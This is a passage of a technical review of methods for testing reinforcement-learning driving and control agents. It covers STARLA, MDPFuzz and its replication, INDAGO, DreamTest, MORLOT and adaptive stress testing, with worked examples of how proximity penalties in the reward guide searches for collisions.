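Agents also crash less when they train on a wider variety of roads. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained by self-play on ten maps collided in 46.6 per cent of tests in traffic controlled by a standard car-following model. The figure fell to 10.1 per cent with 1,000 maps and 7.6 per cent with 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the ten-map training lowered it to 36.6 per cent, while adding three hours lowered it only to 39.8 per cent. Collision penalties may therefore fail to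 produce safe distances unless agents train on a wide range of roads.

### From the simulator to the road

Li and colleagues also tested their parking agent on a real car. In 80 attempts at ordinary spaces, it parked successfully in 75 per cent and collided in 15 per cent, slightly worse than in simulation. In the narrow mechanical slot, it succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts and collided in five. These trials used only the agent trained with both proximity terms, so they cannot show whether the terms made the real car safer.

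A separate experiment with the same agent shows how misleading simulated results can be. Li and colleagues trained one version using CARLA's graphics and another using images reconstructed from real car parks. In simulation, the CARLA version parked successfully in 79.5 per cent of attempts and the other in 82.5 per cent. On the real car, the CARLA version failed all 20 attempts and the other succeeded in 14. An ablation using CARLA's graphics could therefore have measured a penalty's effect precisely in simulation, but for an agent that could not park a real car.

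Unlike pillars, people react to a car. The pedestrians and cyclists in the pavement simulations did not react to the robot, which made avoiding them a demanding test but omitted how people step aside. On a real motorway, when a car leaves a longer gap, another driver may move into it. A distance penalty would then make the car drop back, opening another gap for the next driver. A simulator reproduces this only if its drivers take such gaps as often as real ones do. Delavari and colleagues list limited variety of behaviour and transfer to real roads among the persistent problems for agents trained in CARLA.

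Self-play has a version of this problem because the other drivers are copies of the agent. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* (2026) says that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps, with vehicles that all handled the same way. Sisask and colleagues dispute the second point, saying that Gigaflow gave its vehicles different steering and acceleration.

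The evidence on perception is more encouraging. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving skills learned in self-play carried over to real-world observations after a small adjustment to how the system processes those observations. This makes it more likely that a policy trained in simulation can interpret a real car's sensor data, but it is weaker evidence of how other drivers will respond to the car.

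Accidents are also rare, so measuring a penalty's effect on them takes many drives. Suppose a proximity penalty halves the collision rate, from one in 1,000 drives to one in 2,000. The agents trained with and without the penalty would each need about 24,000 drives before the difference reached two standard errors. A fast simulator can easily run that many, but the result depends on how realistic its traffic is. The same comparison on real roads would involve about 36 collisions, 24 of them in cars without the penalty.

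## Searching for accidents among low-reward episodes

Measuring an accident rate can take thousands of drives, but a tester who only wants to find some accidents can look where they are most likely. STARLA, a test method from Zolfagharian and colleagues, searches for drives with low returns and changes them slightly to see whether a near miss becomes an accident.

### Turning a near miss into a collision

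Zolfagharian and colleagues explain the idea with their highway car. If its reward included a penalty for closeness to the lane border or other vehicles, a search for low returns would lead to drives in which the car comes dangerously close to them. The search picks out the drives most worth altering, without making the car drive worse.

For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a truck travelling at 20 m/s and brakes when the gap is 15 metres. Braking at 8 m/s², it closes about 6 metres of the gap before matching the truck's speed, which leaves 9 metres between them. If the tester adds a smear of dirt to one camera image and the car brakes a second later, the gap has already shrunk to 5 metres, and the car hits the truck. Had the car been due to brake at 40 metres, the same delay would have left it 24 metres behind the truck. With a large enough proximity penalty, the original drive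 with braking at 15 metres has a lower return than one with braking at 40, so the search reaches it first.

### Different drives with the same return

Searching for accidents among low-reward episodes works only if returns are low because the car is close to something. In the highway formula, slow driving also lowers the return. The table below uses w = 0.8, C = 10 and a safe distance of 40 metres.

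| Ten-second drive | Speed | Closeness | Collision | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s with clear space all round | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 30 m/s, 20 m behind another car | 10.0 | −4.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 12 m/s with clear space all round | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 30 m/s, hits a car that cuts in during the last second | 10.0 | −0.8 | −10.0 | −0.8 |
| Stationary in a traffic jam, 2 m behind another car | 0 | −7.6 | 0 | −7.6 |

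The first two drives both earn 0.6 per second, so a search based on return cannot distinguish them, even though one car is merely slow and the other is tailgating at motorway speed with a headway of two-thirds of a second. The search would also select the car crawling at 12 m/s before the tailgater, and the traffic jam before the collision.

Changing the weight would only make the tailgater's return match that of a different drive. At w = 1, for example, it equals the return of a car driving at 15 m/s with clear space. Recording the closeness part of the reward separately would distinguish the first two drives, which would score 0 and −4.0, but the traffic jam would still look like the most dangerous drive of the five.

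### Two more objectives

Zolfagharian and colleagues expected that a search for low returns would miss some dangerous drives. In one of their examples, a car earns reward at every step for exceeding 60 miles per hour, but goes so fast that it is hard to control. In another, the reward penalises only collisions, and a car arrives early by driving very close to others. Both cars earn high returns, so the researchers gave STARLA two further objectives.

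The first is a high predicted probability that the episode contains a functional fault. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicts this probability after training on past episodes labelled as faulty or fault-free.

The other objective is low certainty. At each step, STARLA subtracts the probability of the policy's second choice from the probability of its chosen action, then averages these differences over the episode. If the policy gives braking a probability of 0.48 and carrying on 0.46, the difference is 0.02, and a slightly darker camera image might change the decision. Zolfagharian and colleagues consider this objective most useful when the return is high and the predicted risk is low, so that neither of the other objectives singles out the episode.

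The averaging can hide a single close decision. If the difference is 0.6 at nine steps and 0 at the tenth, the average is 0.54, far above the 0.04 at which STARLA counts an episode as uncertain. STARLA also chooses at random which step to alter, so in this example it has only a one-in-ten chance of picking the close decision.

STARLA archives every episode that meets at least one of the three objectives. In Cart-Pole, the thresholds were a return of 70, a predicted fault probability of 95 per cent and a certainty of 0.04. In Mountain Car, the return threshold was −180.

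### Grouping states by expected reward

The fault predictor cannot learn much from exact states, because hardly any occur twice. The Cart-Pole data contained about 250,000 different states in 2,111 episodes. STARLA therefore groups states using the agent's Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state.

STARLA divides each Q-value by a number d and rounds up, then groups states whose results match for every action. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 7.2 for braking and 6.8 for carrying on becomes (8, 7). A state with values of 7.9 and 6.1 also becomes (8, 7), so they share a group. A larger d produces fewer, broader groups.

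Comparing the Q-values of every action helps to separate states that differ in danger. The slow car and the tailgater above might have the same Q-value for carrying on, since both earn 0.6 per second. But accelerating would raise the slow car's reward, whereas it would bring the tailgater closer to the car ahead. Their Q-values for accelerating should therefore differ, and STARLA will put them in different groups unless d is too large.

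The predictor receives a list of which groups occurred in an episode, without their order. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained it on 70 per cent of the labelled episodes and tested it on the rest. It was 97 per cent accurate in Cart-Pole, using 1,035 groups, and 99 per cent accurate in Mountain Car, using 93 groups. With the narrowest groups they tried, accuracy fell to 63 per cent in Cart-Pole and 79 per cent in Mountain Car. Labelling every episode fault-free would have been about 65 per cent accurate in Cart-Pole and 80 per cent in Mountain Car.

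The accuracy may be high partly because the test was easy. The predictor receives the whole episode, including the end. If the cart runs off its track, the episode probably includes a group of states found only near the edge, so the predictor may be detecting a fault that has already happened. To guide a search, it also has to score near misses higher than safe drives, and the accuracy figures do not measure that.

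The predictor also ignores any group missing from its training data. When Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the agents again, they found an average of 209 new groups in Cart-Pole and eight in Mountain Car. They suggest retraining the predictor as new groups appear.

STARLA depends on Q-values, so it doesn't work with every kind of agent. PPO, for example, which Wang and colleagues used for one of their braking agents, does not normally learn a Q-value for each action. Zolfagharian and colleagues say STARLA needs the training data but not the model's internals. However, *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) excludes STARLA from its comparison of test methods because STARLA applies only to deep Q-learning agents and requires the model's internal logic.

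### How STARLA builds new episodes

STARLA is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates in a population. Its candidates are episodes, stored as lists of states and actions. The first population comes from running the agent from random starting conditions, which for a driving agent could include the weather, time of day and starting position.

STARLA combines two episodes through crossover. It first draws several episodes at random and selects one, favouring those that score well on the objectives. It then picks a random step in that episode, looks for another episode that passes through the same group of states, and swaps their endings.

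Suppose one car follows a truck safely for ten seconds. Another car reaches a similar state, but then the truck brakes and the car nearly hits it. Crossover creates one episode with the safe opening and the near miss, and another with the remaining two parts. STARLA calculates their returns from the reward formula without running the simulator, which saves time. However, the agent has never driven either new episode, and the truck may jump several metres where the two parts join.

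The second way to create an episode is mutation, which alters the state at one random step. On a highway, STARLA could change the weather, adjust the brightness of the camera image or add small black rectangles to imitate dust on the lens. In Cart-Pole, it slightly changes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle. After the change, STARLA runs the rest of the episode in the simulator so that the agent responds to the new state. Mutation is slower than crossover, and STARLA uses it less. Searches ran an average of 128 mutated episodes in Cart-Pole and 139 in Mountain Car.

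STARLA then selects which episodes to keep for the next generation. The best episode on each objective ranks first, so the one with the lowest return is kept even if it scores badly on predicted risk and uncertainty. The others rank higher if few episodes beat them on all three objectives. The search stops when it has met all the objectives or after ten generations.

Finally, STARLA replays the archived episodes in the simulator. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, STARLA shows it the recorded state instead of the current one. If the agent still chooses differently, STARLA discards the episode. STARLA counts an episode as faulty only if it passes this check and actually ends in a fault.

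Showing the agent a recorded state can make it act on a situation it isn't in. Zolfagharian and colleagues compare this to imperfect readings from real sensors. They report that where the agent deviated, 94 per cent of the recorded states in Cart-Pole and 99 per cent in Mountain Car had a cosine distance below 0.25 from the simulator's actual state.

Cosine distance compares the proportions between the numbers in two states and ignores how large the numbers are. In Mountain Car, the bottom of the valley is at about −0.52 and the left edge is at −1.2. If the distance is calculated from raw position and speed, a car standing still at the bottom and one standing still at the edge have a cosine distance of zero. The 99 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the states were physically alike. The groups that Zolfagharian and colleagues examined are better evidence, because positions, speeds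 and angles varied little within them.

In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) also question how realistic the altered episodes are. They add that checking validity only at the end may make the search less efficient, and that STARLA has many settings to tune. In Cart-Pole, 56 per cent of the episodes that STARLA ran during and after an average search did not count as faults, compared with 84 per cent in Mountain Car.

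### Results on Cart-Pole and Mountain Car

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on Cart-Pole, where the fault is running off the track, and on their own version of Mountain Car. In that version, the car has to climb the hill on the right, and crossing the left edge is a fault.

Random testing had the same number of simulator runs as STARLA under each of two budgets. The larger budget includes the 1,500 episodes in STARLA's first population, and the smaller one leaves them out, as if another organisation had already supplied them.

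| Problem | Simulator runs | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Faulty episodes, random testing | STARLA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

These figures are averages, with 20 runs of STARLA for each problem, and all four differences are statistically significant. STARLA's percentage lead shrinks with the larger budget because the additional 1,500 episodes are random for both methods. In Cart-Pole, they add about 500 faulty episodes to each total, so STARLA's lead stays at about 570 faulty episodes.

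The comparison counts simulator runs rather than time. Searches took an average of 89 minutes in Cart-Pole and 65 in Mountain Car. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing might find more faults when simulations are simple and fast, because it can run far more of them in the same time. Counting runs makes more sense for a detailed driving simulator, where each run takes a long time.

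The totals may also include many versions of the same accident. *DreamTest* (2026), which describes another search method, warns that searches starting from recorded failures can replay known ones, and it counts only new failures. With the smaller budget, Zolfagharian and colleagues exclude the faulty episodes in the first population. But if crossover attaches the end of one of those episodes to a different beginning, the result can count as a new faulty episode.

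They also used the faulty episodes to work out when the agents fail. In one Cart-Pole pattern, the cart is near the right-hand edge and the pole leans sharply to the right. To catch the pole, the agent has to push the cart further right, which takes it off the track. Episodes that fit the pattern never include a state where the pole is more upright and the cart still has room to recover. An engineer could use such a pattern to decide what to include in retraining, regardless of how the search found the episodes.

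### How much the reward contributed

None of these results tests the argument about proximity, because Zolfagharian and colleagues used the highway car only as an illustration and did not run STARLA on it. Zolfagharian's 2024 thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, reports the same STARLA results on the two toy problems. Its highway experiment uses the monitoring method SMARLA instead.

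Neither toy problem has a proximity penalty, so a low return in Cart-Pole means only that the episode was short. The cart needs time to reach the edge from near the middle, while a badly balanced pole can fall quickly. The search for low returns may therefore have favoured episodes in which the pole fell, although a fallen pole does not count as a functional fault.

In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 per step, and crossing the left edge ends the episode with the lowest reward. Like a collision penalty, this lowers the return once the fault has happened but gives no warning as the car approaches the edge. STARLA's percentage lead over random testing was smaller here than in Cart-Pole, where the reward has no term for the fault. The problems also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not show how much the reward helped.

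A direct test would remove only the return objective. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared only the complete method with random testing, so STARLA's lead could come mostly from the fault predictor or the certainty objective. It could even come from crossover, since joining a new beginning to a known faulty ending easily makes another faulty episode. Lin and colleagues later compared other reward-guided methods with random testing, but did not include STARLA.

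### When accidents are rare

In random testing, Zolfagharian and colleagues found functional faults in about 33 per cent of their Cart-Pole agent's episodes and 13 per cent of their Mountain Car agent's episodes. They expect agents used in the real world to fail far less often.

Suppose a car crashes once in every 1,000 drives. A first population of 1,500 random drives would contain 1.5 crashes on average, and there is a 22 per cent chance it would contain none. The fault predictor would then have almost nothing to learn from.

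STARLA can supplement these drives with episodes from training, when the agent was less skilled and crashed more. In Cart-Pole, 611 of the 2,111 episodes used to build the predictor came from training. *DreamTest* warns that labels recorded during training can become out of date, because the finished agent may handle a situation it once failed. Zolfagharian and colleagues reduce this problem by favouring later episodes, making them twice as likely to choose the last episode as one from halfway through training.

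A proximity penalty could be more useful for such an agent than for the two in these tests. It lowers the return of a near miss even when there are no recorded crashes to train a predictor on. The tester would still have to separate near misses from slow drives and traffic jams.

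## Reward-guided testing compared with random testing

STARLA's results do not establish whether low returns help a tester find failures. Other methods rely more heavily on the return, and researchers have compared them with random testing on agents that fail fairly often and on agents that rarely fail.

### How MDPFuzz chooses tests

Fuzzing means testing software with large numbers of slightly altered inputs. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) adapts fuzzing to agents that make a series of decisions. It alters only the starting conditions of an episode, such as the positions and angles of the 100 vehicles in a CARLA scene. The agent then drives to the end without interference, so MDPFuzz produces no spliced episodes like those in STARLA.

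MDPFuzz starts with a pool of random tests and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a test from the pool, favouring those whose return is sensitive to small changes.
2. Alter its starting conditions slightly and run the new test.
3. If the new test ends in a failure, record it.
4. If not, add it to the pool when its return is lower than that of the test it came from, or when it passes through unfamiliar states.

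Sensitivity is the change in return divided by the size of the alteration. If moving another car by half a metre lowers the return from 8 to 6, the sensitivity is 4 per metre. MDPFuzz picks that test four times as often as one with a sensitivity of 1. To measure familiarity, it fits a statistical model to the states in earlier tests and estimates how likely the new sequence of states is. A sequence with a likelihood below a threshold counts as unfamiliar.

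The fourth step compares a new test only with its parent. A drive with a return of 7 enters the pool if its parent's return was 8, and to enter it, the drive's offspring must have a return below 7 or reach unfamiliar states. Pang and colleagues assume that a low return signals a high risk of disaster, but they identify failures by events such as a collision, not by the return.

In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found an average of 162 collisions by one CARLA agent in about 3,500 tests. The two hours of random tests that first filled the pool produced one collision. Pang and colleagues did not run random testing for the full 12 hours, but they tried MDPFuzz without the familiarity check and reported that it found fewer failures.

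### A replication on seven tasks

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In one game, the pool stored the final states of episodes instead of their starting conditions, so MDPFuzz was altering episodes that were already over. The code also lacked the version without the familiarity check for three of the four tasks. Once Mazouni and colleagues had added that version and fixed the bugs, it found more failures than the full method in every task except CARLA.

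They then rewrote MDPFuzz from scratch and tested it on seven tasks, including CARLA, aircraft collision avoidance, Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander. Each method had 5,000 tests per task, including the 1,000 that the two fuzzers used to fill their pools. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six tasks, and all three methods did equally well on Lunar Lander.

The version without the familiarity check did at least as well as the full method on every task. It found 33 per cent more failures on CARLA and 175 per cent more in aircraft collision avoidance. It was also faster, because checking familiarity more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA.

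These results suggest that returns are useful for guiding tests, but they do not isolate the effect of using returns. Some of the fuzzers' advantage over random testing may come from altering earlier tests instead of drawing new ones. A fuzzer that altered tests in the same way without using returns would have been a fairer comparison.

Lunar Lander was the hardest of the seven tasks to test, because the agent failed only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Mazouni and colleagues ran 4 million evenly spaced tests to map the agent's failures, and found that they were clustered. Neither fuzzer beat random testing, even though a search that follows falling returns should have been able to find those clusters.

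### Agents that rarely fail

Lin and colleagues tested only agents that failed in fewer than 0.5 per cent of random tests. They counted the tests each method needed to find its first failure and averaged the counts over 20 runs. Humanoid, the fourth task in the table, is a simulated two-legged robot that must walk without falling.

| Task | Failures per 100,000 random tests | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | QD | Prior Random Testing |
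|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 | 525 |

CureFuzz, a variant of MDPFuzz, scores tests for curiosity instead of familiarity, and QD searches for failures across different kinds of behaviour. Both also use reward. Prior Random Testing, Lin and colleagues' own method, spreads tests evenly without using reward, and prioritises conditions that a person would expect to be difficult, such as a cart that starts near one end of its range, already moving fast.

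MDPFuzz needed nearly five times as many tests as random testing to find a first failure on Cart-Pole, but fewer than a twentieth as many on Mountain Car. The differences on Lunar Lander and Humanoid could easily be chance. In random testing, the number of tests before the first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the mean of 20 runs has a standard error of about 22 per cent. The Humanoid agent's failure rate implies that random testing would need about 893 tests on average, so the reported result of 1,261 was probably high by chance.

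The Mountain Car result also appears to leave out the 2,000 passing tests that Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz to fill its pool. With those included, MDPFuzz needed about 2,096 tests, almost as many as random testing. At this agent's failure rate, a tester collecting 2,000 random passes would have about a two-in-three chance of finding a failure along the way. MDPFuzz would still save effort for someone who wanted many failures, because the pool has to be filled only once.

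The fuzzers beat random testing on Cart-Pole in Mazouni and colleagues' replication but lost heavily to it in Lin and colleagues' study. Mazouni and colleagues counted all the failures in 5,000 tests, which favours a method that finds one cluster of failures and keeps returning to it. Their Cart-Pole agent also failed more often than Lin and colleagues' did. Only Lunar Lander had a comparably low failure rate in the replication, and on that task the studies agree that the fuzzers had no clear advantage.

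### Where the low rewards are

To explain the differences between tasks, Lin and colleagues mapped the return of thousands of random tests according to their starting conditions.

In Cart-Pole, every pass has the same return, so MDPFuzz never keeps a passing test because of its return. Sensitivity is also zero unless a small alteration causes a failure. This explains why the return didn't help, but not why MDPFuzz did so much worse than random testing. That is probably because MDPFuzz starts from tests the agent has passed and changes them only slightly. If failures are clustered, tests close to a pass will usually pass too.

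In Lunar Lander, the failures lie towards one corner of the map. MDPFuzz ran many of its tests in the middle, where returns were also low but the agent landed safely.

In Mountain Car, the car loses 1 per step and fails if it takes more than 200 steps to reach the top, so a return of −190 means it was ten steps from failing. A search for lower returns leads directly to failures because both the return and the definition of failure depend on the number of steps. In Zolfagharian and colleagues' terms, these failures are reward faults. Mountain Car is therefore weak evidence that searching for low returns also finds functional faults such as collisions.

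On the Humanoid map, some failures are close to tests with middling returns, but tests with high returns also surround these failures. MDPFuzz found a failure quickly in some runs and slowly in others. Its longest search took 5,135 tests, while the longest random search took 3,069.

### Applying the pattern to a proximity penalty

None of Lin and colleagues' tasks involves road driving, so applying their findings to a proximity penalty is an inference. The highway formula can produce several of the same patterns in a single set of tests.

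Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 200 metres from a stationary lorry. It brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it detects the lorry, and the tester varies the detection distance by changing the weather. The table gives the results over ten seconds, with w = 1 and a safe distance of 40 metres.

| Detection distance (m) | Gap after stopping (m) | Reward for speed | Closeness penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
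| 150 | 94 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 120 | 64 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 44 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 80 | 24 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 60 | 4 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If MDPFuzz starts with 80 metres of visibility, reducing visibility lowers the return, so it keeps those tests and moves towards a collision. If it starts with 120 metres, improving visibility lowers the return because the car stops sooner and travels a shorter distance. The search then moves towards clearer weather and safer drives, much as MDPFuzz spent its time on safe landings in Lunar Lander. Without the proximity penalty, the return would keep rising as visibility worsened until the car crashed, and a search for low returns would always move away from danger.

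A tester could avoid the false lead by following the closeness penalty alone. When the car stops within 40 metres of the lorry, the penalty would work as the return does in Mountain Car. At longer distances it would be zero for every drive, as uninformative as the return in Cart-Pole. This problem grows as the car improves, because a well-trained car will stop more than 40 metres short in almost every test. The tester could instead calculate closeness with a safe distance of 100 metres, which would not affect how the car drives.

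A longer distance would not help with failures that have no near misses around them. If the car fails to recognise lorries of one colour, it may stop 44 metres short of all other lorries and hit a lorry of that colour at full speed. The returns from the successful drives would not guide a search towards that colour.

### Learning from past failures

A tester can train a program to predict which tests will fail, instead of following the reward. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents a tool for this called INDAGO. It trains a small neural network on the agent's training episodes to predict from the starting conditions whether an episode will pass or fail. It then alters possible tests to raise their predicted chance of failure, and simulates only the tests with the highest predicted chance.

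Biagiola and Tonella tested it on a parking agent and on a car that follows a track using camera images. The car fails if it leaves the road. The table gives the average number of failures in 100 tests.

| Method | Parking | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 |
| Random candidates with the highest predicted risk | 13 | 5 |
| INDAGO with hill climbing | 13 | 11 |
| INDAGO with a genetic algorithm | 27 | 42 |
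| Repeating failures from training | 31 | 13 |

Hill climbing improves one test at a time, whereas the genetic algorithm works on a population, as STARLA does. Both versions in the table started from failures recorded during training. They did well even though only about a quarter of the episodes the network labelled as failures actually failed. A tester can tolerate that error rate when random testing finds only one failure in 100 tests. In parking, however, repeating old failures found more failures than INDAGO did.

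A second experiment comes closer to testing a proximity term. Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents on easier versions of the tasks, which left only 13 driving failures and 17 parking failures to train the networks on. They compared a network trained on pass/fail labels with one trained on a continuous measure. For driving, the measure was the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track during the episode. INDAGO found an average of ten driving failures in 100 tests with this measure and three with the labels.

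The driving agent's reward also penalises distance from the track centre, so this is evidence that such a term can help a tester when failures are rare. But the measure used only the worst moment of each drive and left out the reward's terms for speed and progress, so the total return might have been a poorer guide.

For parking, the continuous measure was episode length, which worked no better than the labels. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that a long episode may only mean the space was far away. The parking reward has a similar weakness, because it falls at every step in proportion to the distance from the space.

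### Labels that go out of date

*DreamTest* (October 2026) reruns recorded tests with the finished agent to measure how many of their labels have gone out of date. In parking, only 2 per cent of 4,547 labels changed, but failures were rare, and 71 of them, about 60 per cent, became passes. In driving, 10 per cent of labels changed. 227 failures became passes and 291 passes became failures, so training had also made some tests harder for the agent.

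*DreamTest* trains a world model on every step of the training episodes, not just on their starting conditions and labels. The model is a network that predicts what the agent will observe and do next, when the episode will end and whether it will end in failure. Given a new test, the model simulates several possible episodes and averages their predicted risk of failure. It also learns to predict rewards, but the risk score does not use these predictions.

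Each method then proposed 50 tests, and *DreamTest* counted only failures that were not already in the training records. In parking, the best version of the new method found an average of 14.5 such failures, compared with 11.2 for the best rival that also learned from training records. Random testing and MDPFuzz each found 0.5, and MDPFuzz without the familiarity check found 0.7. A fuzzer has little chance to improve on its first attempts in 50 tests, and a reward that depends on distance to the parking space may also have been a poor guide.

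In driving, the new method found 12.2 new failures, while the best competing method found 6.8. It did this by scoring 3,000 fresh candidates and running those with the highest predicted risk. Its searches that started from recorded failures found fewer than five new failures, because many of their 50 tests repeated known ones.

### Many failures or many kinds of failure

The number of failures a test method finds can make it look more useful than it is, because 40 failures on the same bend may all have one cause. Researchers usually measure the variety of failures by recording the path the agent took in each failed test and grouping similar paths. They count the groups a method reached, and often also calculate how evenly its failures are spread between them. On the scale that Biagiola and Tonella use, 40 failures divided equally between four groups score 100 per cent. If 37 are in one group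 and the other three have one each, the score is 25 per cent.

In driving, INDAGO's genetic algorithm found more failures than its hill climbing search (42 compared with 11) but scored lower on this measure (13 per cent compared with 87 per cent). Most of the genetic algorithm's failures were therefore variations on the same behaviour.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) introduces INDAGO-Nexus, a tool that searches for tests that are likely to fail and that differ from those it has already chosen. In parking, it found a median of seven distinct kinds of failure, compared with five for INDAGO, but fewer failures in total, 10 against 14.5. In driving, it found 5.5 kinds compared with three, and reached its first failure in about a third of the time, although Bartlett and colleagues ran some of the driving tests on a different, much faster computer.

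Reward-guided methods can miss whole groups of failures. On Cart-Pole, QD never found the failures that occur when the cart starts almost still at the far left, because after finding one failure it concentrated on variations of that failure. Lin and colleagues doubt that more tests would have helped. In the replication of MDPFuzz, random testing on CARLA found a wide range of failures, while the fuzzers concentrated on clusters that random testing had seldom reached. A tester with enough simulator time would learn more by using both random testing and a fuzzer.

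A method can look better or worse depending on how many groups the researcher divides the failures into. *DreamTest* therefore repeats the count with every number of groups from 2 to 40. The new method reached the most groups at almost every setting.

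## Tests that search directly for small distances

A tester can ignore the car's reward and search directly for small distances. In the earlier example, where the car brakes for a stationary lorry, a search for low returns can move towards clear weather, but a search for the smallest gap after stopping moves towards the collision from any starting point.

Tests that search directly for small distances reverse the proximity penalty. The tester, or a vehicle the tester controls, earns reward for bringing the tested car close to a lane border or another road user. The tester doesn't need to know what reward the car received in training, and can use the same search on a car that follows hand-written rules.

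### A separate distance for each requirement

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) introduced a test method called MORLOT in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*. They used it to test TransFuser, a neural network that drives in CARLA using a camera and a laser scanner. MORLOT is a reinforcement learning agent. At each step it makes one small change to the scene, such as adjusting the steering of the vehicle in front, the speed of a pedestrian or the thickness of the fog.

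The tested car has six requirements. It must stay in its lane, avoid vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects such as traffic signs, reach its destination in time and obey traffic lights. For each of the first five, MORLOT receives

reward = 1 / distance to a violation, or 1,000,000 if the violation occurs

with distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Traffic lights have no such distance, so MORLOT receives a reward for them only after the car has broken the rule.

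Adding these rewards would hide how close the car came to any one violation. If the car is 0.25 from violating each of three requirements, the sum is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If it is 0.1 from hitting a vehicle and 1 from violating each of the other two, the sum is again 12, although a collision is much closer. MORLOT therefore keeps a separate table of Q-values for each requirement. At each step, it selects the not-yet-violated requirement that had the highest reward in the previous step, and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value in that requirement's table. Ul Haq and colleagues also wanted to avoid giving each requirement a fixed share of the testing time, since some may be impossible to violate.

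MORLOT had ten four-hour runs on each of three roads. On average, it found violations of 3.1 of the six requirements on a straight road, 2.9 on a left turn and 2.4 on a right turn. Random testing found 1.6, 1.7 and 0.9. The biggest difference was in collisions with vehicles, which MORLOT caused in 22 of its 30 runs and random testing in none.

### The replication

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that the original code had counted collisions differently for the two methods. For random testing, it relied on calculated distances. When the simulator's sensors detected a collision, the calculated distance was usually close to zero but not zero, so the code recorded no violation. For MORLOT, the code set the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor detected a collision.

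Giamattei and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 runs per road and ran random testing both ways. The table gives the average number of violations in four hours.

| Road | MORLOT | Random testing, with sensors | Random testing, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Once collisions detected by the sensors counted for both methods, MORLOT had no significant advantage over random testing. On the left turn, random testing caused an average of 9.2 collisions with vehicles per run, close to MORLOT's 9.6. The code had recorded none of them when it used distances alone.

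Part of the explanation is that MORLOT stored each situation as a string of exact numbers. The same string rarely recurred, so MORLOT could seldom reuse what it had learned. Giamattei and colleagues also blame rewards that gave contrasting or useless feedback. The reward for missing the destination starts high and falls as the car makes progress, almost regardless of what the tester does. The reward for approaching fixed objects was high on average, perhaps because a car passes signs and posts on any drive, but neither method ever made the car hit one. After finding the easier violations, MORLOT spent its remaining time trying to cause this apparently impossible collision, even though it kept the requirements separate.

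Giamattei and colleagues then built a simpler tester with one objective, a collision with the vehicle in front. They kept the reward for that objective but replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike. The new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn. A table-based agent with the same single objective did no better than random testing, so removing the contrasting rewards was not enough.

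The distance reward showed a weakness on the left turn, where the agent learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the tested car. This reduced the distance but rarely caused a collision. Under random testing, the front vehicle mostly went straight on, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped with its tail in the tested car's lane, where TransFuser ran into it. The right turn was the only case in which collisions became more frequent as the average distance fell. On the straight road, the agent caused more collisions than random testing without getting closer on average. Giamattei and colleagues suggest rewarding the probability of a collision instead, which would account for speed as well as distance.

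### Adaptive stress testing

A tester with enough control over the traffic can make almost any car crash. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, therefore searches for the most likely failure. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The tester controls how the pedestrians accelerate and how much error there is in the car's sensors. Its reward has three parts:

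- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × distance if time runs out without a collision, where distance is the final gap in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian
- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M measures how unusual the tester's action is

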